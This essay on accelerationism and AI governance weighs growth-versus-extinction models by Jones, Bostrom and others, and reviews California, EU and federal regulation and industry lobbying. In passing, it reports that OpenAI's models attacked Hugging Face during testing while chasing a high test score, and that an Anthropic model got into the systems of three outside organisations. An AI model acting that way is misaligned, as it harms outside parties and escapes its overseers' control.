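The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI start-ups. Andreessen argues that everything good comes from economic growth, and that only technology can keep growth going because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He supports "accelerationism", meaning "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He says there is a campaign against technology and life, whose names include "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

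The first "patron saint" listed at the end of Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped start an online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Its early texts used physics to argue that life and intelligence spread because they are good at capturing energy, and that people should therefore help them spread. Even if the physics is right, the result might not be good for people, and some early e/acc texts professed no particular loyalty to biological life. Andreessen's version is easier to defend because he wants machines that work for humans.

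Later versions of accelerationism are more selective. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", which would speed up defensive technologies such as vaccines and computer security ahead of dangerous ones. Critics also apply the label to people who would not choose it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström (2026) accuses both Amodei and the philosopher Nick Bostrom of arguing for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent". But in September Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI development, which hardly fits the label.

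These arguments for faster AI progress all draw on an older defence of innovation without prior permission. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. American internet policy in the 1990s worked roughly like this. Nobody needed a licence to start an online shop or a search engine, and the United States came to dominate the industry.

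### Markets, deaths and cautious regulators

Accelerationists argue that markets spread the benefits of inventions widely. Andreessen calls innovation "inherently philanthropic", citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. The estimate is good evidence that people gain a lot from inventions on average. But Nordhaus used business productivity figures, which do not subtract harms such as pollution, and an average cannot show that a particular invention is safe.

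Supporters of faster AI progress also argue that delay kills people. Andreessen claims that any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Caution can certainly be deadly. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's retreat from nuclear power caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly through air pollution from the coal plants that replaced the reactors. But if a regulator who delays a cure is a murderer, so is a company whose haste kills people. Calling the deaths murder therefore doesn't settle whether delay or haste would kill more people.

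The third claim is that regulators notice harms more readily than forgone benefits. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. She became a national hero. When a reviewer approves a bad drug, everyone can see the victims, but people who die because a good drug was delayed usually never know that it could have saved them. The ban on strep A vaccine trials that Grace describes may have been a mistake of this kind.

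It is less clear that governments have this bias about AI. Its benefits have powerful advocates, including companies worth trillions of dollars. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. A leader who thinks this way is unlikely to overlook the disadvantages of going slowly.

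Andreessen also attacks the precautionary principle, which in its strongest form requires people to prove that a technology is safe before they use it. He says it "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". That is a fair objection to the strongest form, but a 90-day waiting period or a test for dangerous abilities would be much less demanding. Judging such a rule requires knowing how much risk the benefits would justify.

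### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when a society should accept a chance of extinction in return for faster growth. In his economic model, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* but carries a probability *δ* that humanity dies out, and the society must decide how many years to continue.

The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Jones measures wellbeing with a standard utility function:

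*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here *c* is consumption, and γ (gamma) is the curvature, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of *c*, and wellbeing can rise without limit. If γ is more than 1, wellbeing can never exceed *ū*, however rich people become. Death has a utility of zero.

1. **The value of life.** Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. Jones calls this ratio *v*.
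2. **The cost of another year of AI.** Society loses a fraction *δv* of its consumption in expectation. If *δ* is 1 percent, that is 6 percent.
3. **The gain.** Consumption rises by *g*, which Jones sets at 10 percent.
4. **The decision.** Society should continue as long as *δv* is less than *g*. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to live for and less need of extra money. At a risk of 1 percent a year, they should stop when *v* reaches 10.

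How soon this happens depends heavily on γ:

| Curvature (γ) | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss from another year of AI development is equivalent to 12 percent of consumption and the gain is only 10, so society should stop at once, regardless of the curvature of the utility function. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. An estimate that reflected the real uncertainty could easily include both, so the model does not settle whether AI development should continue. It does show that a huge increase in wealth may justify surprisingly little risk.

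In a richer version, society takes a single gamble. Either everyone dies at once, or AI permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. AI may also halve the death rate from other causes, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones even allows for a "singularity" that makes everyone infinitely rich immediately. These are the largest risks of extinction worth taking:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
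|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, it can be reasonable to refuse infinite wealth because of an 8 percent risk. The average American already enjoys six sevenths of the greatest wellbeing that wealth could bring, and ordinary growth would deliver about half of the rest over the long run. Infinite wealth would add only the remaining fourteenth, or 7.1 percent.

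The economic case for accepting serious danger from AI depends much more on medical progress than on economic growth. A person who is already rich gains little from another car but a great deal from another century of life. Extinction and ordinary death also both end a person's life, so a lower risk of one can make up for a higher risk of the other.

Jones lists important omissions from the model. Its planner treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though many people think extinction is much worse. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research could reduce the danger while society waits. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension by Houlden (2024), adds this possibility. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

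### When people can learn before they commit

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector of the economy, such as education or the media, can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If people discover that the new technology does great damage, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

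In the main example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, each year without a disaster lowers this probability, to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. When a disaster strikes, half the sectors that have switched to the new technology are stuck with it, and the damage is one to five times what the technology produces.

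A sector should switch to a new technology when the yearly gain exceeds the expected yearly loss from a disaster that leaves the sector stuck. In one example, the damage would be twice the sector's output, and the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year while the old one improves by 2 percent. At first, the new technology is no more productive than the old, and the chance of such a disaster is 0.5 percent a year. After 29 years, that chance has fallen to about 0.14 percent, and the new technology is 19 percent more productive. The loss from getting stuck would be about 135 times the old technology's yearly output, so the expected loss is just under 19 percent of that output, and switching becomes worthwhile.

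In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, all the sectors together take about 40 years to adopt a technology that improves by 2.6 percent a year. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, they should take almost 60. The model assumes that a more capable technology also does more damage, so faster progress justifies slower adoption. At a 4 percent discount rate, a net harm that starts at $1 a year costs $71 in total if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, but $500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. If the harms are small, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

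Private firms adopt the technology too early because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, where the firm in the example counts the square root of the damage, it would switch about five years too soon. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, so a sector that endangers democracy could be among the first to switch. A tax on each sector equal to the harm it ignores would correct this, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damage. A simpler rule would keep the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it had a longer record of safety.

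Two features of the model limit how well it applies to frontier companies. First, it assumes the technology improves at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it, so the results support limits on risky uses of AI more directly than limits on building it. Second, it assumes people learn about the danger just by waiting. Defenders of permissionless innovation would reply that people learn by using a technology, and Acemoglu and Lensman agree that this could justify early experiments in a few sectors.

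Others would rather hold companies liable for harm after it happens than restrict them in advance. In a model by Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, liability often works better. This is a good argument only for harms that a company could pay for.

### Risking death to live longer

Bostrom, who did much to popularise the idea of existential risk from AI, gives the most careful defence of Andreessen's argument about deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares AI development to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

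Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's death rate, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now would raise life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

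The 97 percent is the break-even point when the alternative is never building superintelligence. Most advocates of constraint want to build it later and more safely, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. In the table, safety progress is the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year.

| Safety progress | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
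|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% a year | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delaying the launch is worthwhile as long as a year of research saves more people than other causes kill in the meantime. If the initial risk is 20 percent and research cuts it by 10 percent a year, the first year removes about 2 percentage points of risk. In the model, 2.5 percent of people die of other causes each year, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so a year's delay kills about 2 percent of people who would otherwise have survived. The gain and loss are nearly equal, and the best time to launch is after eight months, when the risk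 is about 19 percent.

The 2.5 percent annual death rate is much too high for short delays. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over a remaining life of 40 years, but most people die old. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive. Using that rate in the same formula lengthens the best delay in the example from eight months to nearly 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The best delay is actually a little shorter, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. There is still a case for hurrying, but the simple model greatly overstates it.

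Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the wait. If people care less about the distant future, centuries of extra life are worth less to them, so they should wait longer. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also much better, they should hurry.

Bostrom prefers to develop the system quickly, then pause before deploying it widely, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to progress rapidly once researchers can study the actual system, then to yield diminishing returns. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for another year, and 5 percent after that. If the system starts with a 20 percent risk, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years.

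This is a weaker argument against constraint than it first appears. The pause is several times as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and judging by the race models, competing companies would cut it short. Bostrom thinks a leader could use its lead to work on safety, but notes that any lead is now only a few months. He is also wary of government pauses, which could come too early, drive the work into secret military projects, or become a permanent ban. He doesn't say how likely any of these is, and says that his models alone do not support any particular policy.

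### Whose welfare counts

Bostrom's numbers cover only people alive today. He calls this a "person-affecting" perspective and leaves future generations for later work. The restriction matters a great deal because extinction, unlike the deaths of an ordinary year, would also prevent future generations from existing. In 2003, Bostrom showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk and one counted everyone who might ever live. Discussing the new paper on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that it may be one part of a more complex view.

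Counting future people does not always favour caution. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, since superintelligence might protect people from other catastrophes. In Jones's model, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk of a singularity from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because every later generation also lives longer. If 91 percent seems absurd, that is a reason to doubt how the model adds up lives.

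People alive today also have different interests. Bostrom points out that a sick or elderly person cannot wait decades for a cure, while a healthy child can. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so in Jones's model they would accept more risk than rich people. These differences are serious reasons not to let comfortable people, or a company, decide alone. Surgery is also a poor comparison here, because a heart patient can refuse the operation.

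### Whether the benefits need a faster frontier

People could get many of the benefits of AI by making better use of models that already exist. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives the best-known reasons to expect this to take time. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades, rather than to a superintelligent being with a will of its own. They mean the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction, and a recommendation about how to treat it.

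Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion, as a review in Jotwell explains. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion is the slow adoption of that tool by law firms. Each stage has its own obstacles. A model that passes a bar exam may still make mistakes that are unacceptable in legal practice, and firms have to reorganise their work before they gain much from it. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes later work in which Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors propose measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

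If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, slowing frontier development sacrifices fewer benefits than accelerationists think. A hospital that has not yet learned to use last year's model loses little if next year's arrives late. Using research chips to serve customers during a pause could also make current models cheaper. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that governments should slow frontier development. They expect society to have time to adapt, so they favour resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks, over drastic intervention.

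The weakness in this argument is that slow adoption delays most of a new model's benefits but does not delay accidents in the laboratory. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing, before any law firm or hospital had adopted them.

Spending on AI has also grown faster than the word "normal" might suggest. But even Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year equals only about 0.2 percent of American GDP, and spending doesn't measure how much customers benefit. In a November 2026 talk, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian Lee Vinsel argued that people were adopting generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable.

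Narayanan and Kapoor have so far clarified their thesis without abandoning it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that normal does not mean mundane or predictable, and announced a book for 2027. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that they seem to allow for something close to AGI within a few decades. If so, they disagree with people who fear AGI partly about speed, and "normal" is an odd word for such an outcome.

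The benefit that matters most in Jones's and Bostrom's calculations is longer life. Existing models cannot cure ageing, and better ones might lead to a cure sooner. Still, Bostrom accepts that specialised AI could produce a medical breakthrough without anyone launching a general superintelligence. The world could then wait longer for superintelligence, since fewer people would die in the meantime. The hope of longer lives is therefore a strong reason to put money and chips into medical AI, but a weaker one to develop every ability as fast as possible.

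### Whether past technologies are a fair sample

Andreessen's confidence rests largely on history. He argues that people responded to starvation with the Green Revolution and to pandemics with vaccines. He could have added that many earlier warnings about technology look foolish now. This record should make anyone hesitate before predicting disaster, and it includes harmful inventions, such as leaded petrol, that people eventually replaced.

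The historical record could not include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Humanity's survival of past technologies is therefore weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

The comparison with electricity also fails if AI can eventually replace people in every kind of work. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others to humans, who could also switch a machine off or redesign it. theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything a human can. That is too simple, since a very capable AI could still be obedient, and a less capable one could still help somebody make a weapon. But electricity becomes a less useful comparison as AI gets closer to doing everything.

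### What profit measures

People's willingness to buy a product shows that it is worth something to them, but the product's profits don't show whether it does more good than harm. This is a problem for accelerationists, who often treat commercial success as evidence that a technology is good for people. Suppose two AI models would each bring users $500 billion of benefits, and the developer would keep 2 percent of that, or $10 billion. The first is expected to do $100 billion of harm to other people, and the second $1 trillion. Unless the developer has to pay for some of the harm, both models are equally profitable, although releasing the first would make the world $400 billion better off and releasing the second would make it $500 billion worse off.

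Profit is an even worse guide to how fast companies should go. If one company releases a model a month before its rival releases one just as good, the public gains only a month's use of it, but the company may win the whole market. Nordhaus's 2 percent is the share innovators keep of the value of having an invention at all, and it doesn't measure the reward for being first. A company can therefore earn too little from a useful invention and still have too much reason to rush it.

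## Whether AI can be governed without changing who holds economic power

Governments already stop many companies from profiting by rushing products to market. An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and a drug company cannot sell a medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe and works. Most advocates of constraining AI development want existing institutions to regulate it in a similar way.

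Some critics, mostly on the left, think rules on AI will fail as long as a few companies own the technology. Market liberals think the rules would protect those companies by keeping smaller rivals out.

### Regulating AI like aircraft or medicines

In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required drug companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. After thalidomide, Congress also required them to prove that the drugs worked. The companies remained privately owned and very profitable. This is good evidence that a government can control a powerful industry without changing who owns it.

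But Congress acted only after people had been hurt, which would be too late for the worst AI risks. Regulators can also grow so close to the companies they supervise that the rules serve those companies instead of the public, a problem known as *regulatory capture*. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, the US aviation regulator let Boeing employees approve much of the design on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Still, flying is very safe, so a partly captured regulator may be much better than none.

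Developers in the United States don't need a government agency's approval to release a frontier model, though the federal government has used other powers to delay a few releases. State AI laws rely mainly on disclosure.

### What California requires

California first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required large developers to test for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and that eight of the state's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

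A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

- They must publish a safety framework and follow it.
- They must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it.
- They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- They may not punish certain employees who report catastrophic dangers.

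A violation of SB 53 can cost a company up to $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company can also rewrite its safety framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. So the law makes it harder to break a promise quietly, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

California's AI safety law was stronger before the industry lobbied against it, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. An earlier version would eventually have required outside audits. Late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

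California's SB 53 got its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Pho reports that the state did not think the attack had to be reported. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, and this attack injured nobody. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The company had opposed the original law. In August, however, it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

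California is still pursuing enforcement. Its attorney general opened a formal investigation of the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). That month Newsom also signed two laws creating state systems to certify AI evaluators and register auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. All three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

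Supporters call this approach "trust but verify". Companies decide how to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and the state checks what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends it as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. The report's list of contributors also shows how hard it is to keep regulators and companies apart. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group that inspired SB 53, has since joined Anthropic. An adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the state office that receives the incident reports. These moves do not prove that anyone's advice was biased, since people who understand frontier AI are scarce and in high demand. But the state also needs such experts to verify what companies tell it, and the companies can pay them much more.

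### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

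At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. In Gan's main scenario, a month's delay would cost Anthropic about $48 billion at its first-day share price. If that scenario is roughly right, a company might sensibly prefer the fine to the delay. Losing European customers would be a stronger threat. A Commission spokesman raised that possibility in September, saying the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

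The EU's AI Office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, and it also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. The office wanted information about the attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three outside organisations.

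Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) explains that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. A legal analysis in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) concludes that a model still in testing may fall outside the Act however dangerous it is.

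California's law has much the same gap, because legislators in both places thought of AI as a product. An AI model can attack someone before its developer has sold it, whereas a new aircraft endangers few people while it is in the hangar. Governments could close the gap without a new kind of institution. American drug companies need permission to test a new drug on people, well before they may sell it, and governments could similarly require AI developers to get permission to train or test a dangerous model.

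The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus delayed most of them until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that member states gave final approval in June.

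Industry had asked for a delay, but the technical standards were also late. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that it has since updated. The postponement did not satisfy Raposo, who thought the Act too strict and called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). The rules for frontier models kept their original timetable, so the EU weakened its control over uses of AI much more than its control over the companies developing those models.

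### The case for changing who owns AI

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, thinks rules of this kind don't address the main problem. In *Artificial Power* (2025), Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West argue that a few companies control the computing power, data and routes to customers that anyone building AI needs. This lets them decide what AI is for, and makes governments and smaller companies depend on them. Even Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google for computing power.

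AI Now wants regulation that requires developers to show that their systems are safe, and it objects to letting them evaluate themselves. It also wants to reduce the companies' power through competition law, stronger unions and local campaigns against data centres, because it expects powerful companies to defeat or rewrite any rule that would cost them much.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use history to argue that better technology does not automatically make most people better off. In medieval England, landlords and the Church kept much of the gain from new mills. When a clergyman called Herbert built his own windmill in 1191, the abbot of Bury St Edmunds, who charged people to use his mills, ordered it destroyed. British wages rose slowly during the early Industrial Revolution and much faster later, which Acemoglu and Johnson attribute partly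 to unions and the spread of the vote. They propose breaking up the largest technology companies, taxing digital advertising, and paying for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the most quoted version of the argument. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to grow more of them. Chiang thought this described Silicon Valley better than it described any machine, since companies already pursued growth without asking whether they should. In the New Yorker in 2023, he compared AI to the consulting firm McKinsey, because both let managers make harsh decisions and avoid the blame.

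Chiang explains well why a company can do harm that none of its employees would choose on their own. But a fear about AI can resemble a fear about capitalism and still be correct. The models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a high score on a test, and a publicly owned laboratory could have trained them the same way.

Public ownership of AI would remove one reason to hurry, but states would still compete with each other, perhaps with more secrecy. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. In 1979, an anthrax leak from one of its laboratories in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

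Breaking up AI companies could even make the race worse, since danger in the race models rises with the number of competitors. Not every remedy has this problem. Making Google sell its cloud business, for example, would add no new developer and would stop one competitor from controlling another's supply of chips. But courts are slow to order such changes. Lau and colleagues note that in September 2026 a federal judge refused to break up Google's advertising technology business.

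Acemoglu and Johnson's argument is stronger on who gets the money. A perfectly enforced safety test would not raise an illustrator's wages or give workers a say in how their employer uses AI. People who care mainly about those things have good reason to want a change in ownership or bargaining power, whatever the pace of development. The danger of an accident is easier to reduce with rules, if governments are willing to adopt them.

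### How governments come to depend on an industry

The classic reason to doubt that AI can be governed without changing who holds economic power comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), he pointed out that governments need businesses to invest, because voters punish leaders when jobs disappear. If a policy makes investment less profitable, businesses invest less, and the government suffers for it. This would happen even if lobbying were illegal, and no executive has to threaten anybody or even think about politics. Political scientists call this the *structural power of business*.

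The American economy has given AI companies a lot of this power. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software was about 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. He added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other businesses would have invested more, so growth would not have vanished. A president worried about the next election might still not want to risk ending the boom. Lau and colleagues quote a September 2026 post in which President Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry".

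Governments have imposed expensive rules on drugs, cars, banks and polluters, and those industries continued to invest, so Lindblom's theory is too strong if it means that business always wins. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argues more narrowly that companies usually get their way on technical questions that few voters follow, because politicians rely on their expertise. Their advantage shrinks when the public starts paying attention.

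In November 2026, the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres across ten states, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans could affect about 45 percent of the data centre capacity planned in the United States. Towns traditionally compete for investment, so these results are some evidence against Lindblom's mechanism, but it probably has more force in Washington. A town that rejects a data centre avoids the noise and the demand for electricity, and loses little of the growth in share prices and tax revenue that a national government would have to give up.

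### Lobbying and election money

AI companies spend little on federal lobbying relative to what they earn. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million for 2025, an amount Anthropic now earns in less than half an hour. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, reported about $26 million. These totals leave out state lobbying and most of the work of trade associations and friendly think tanks. Even so, the industry could afford to spend far more, and it would if money alone were enough to get the laws it wants.

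The industry's election spending is larger and easier to follow. Super PACs are American campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums but not coordinate with candidates. The best known on its side is Leading the Future, which wants a single federal AI law to replace state ones. Gage lists donations of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs that set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them.

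Super PACs focused on AI had reported spending $72.3 million by November 6, according to Gage. Groups that wanted tighter rules spent $44.4 million of this, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. The industry's total is much less than Leading the Future's largest donors gave, so that group may have money left, or the count may be incomplete. Some of the money for tighter rules also came from an AI company, Anthropic, which gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026.

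Most of the Republicans that the industry's side backed lost, and so did its biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It had changed tactics before election day as it faced a backlash from both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Two groups that wanted stricter rules targeted 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost.

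These results do not show that AI policy decided the races. Democrats won by wide margins almost everywhere, so groups that opposed Republicans would have looked successful whatever they advertised. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but people can call an issue important and still vote the way they would have without it. Hashim thinks AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. A safer conclusion is that the industry's spending did not save its candidates once voters had turned against their party. The cryptocurrency industry had more success in 2024, when it spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown and he lost, but few voters had strong views about cryptocurrency.

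### What the public wants and what legislatures have passed

Most Americans have wanted slower AI development for years. In a July 2023 YouGov poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72 percent preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up. Gallup asked a more careful question in 2025, and 80 percent, including large majorities of Republicans and Democrats, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Only 9 percent put speed first.

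Congress has passed no law limiting frontier development. It came closest to acting against the public's view in 2025, when Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In September 2026 senators tried to pass two AI safety bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Republicans blocked both. One was a Republican bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes. The other came from the Democrat Mark Warner on September 29. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives its main provisions:

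- A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Frontier developers would give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would also have to adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

Ted Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and said that a federal law also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. The same day, Trump hosted the heads of the AI companies, who signed a voluntary accord. When reporters asked why anybody should trust them to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the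 biggest share sales in history would put safety before profit.

One senator's objection is weak evidence that the industry controls Congress. Warner will keep trying, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), and the Senate never held an ordinary vote that would have shown how many members supported the bill. Cruz was also working with senators from both parties on his own bill about catastrophic risk. Negotiators had discussed giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan, 2026). Those talks then stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold, 2026).

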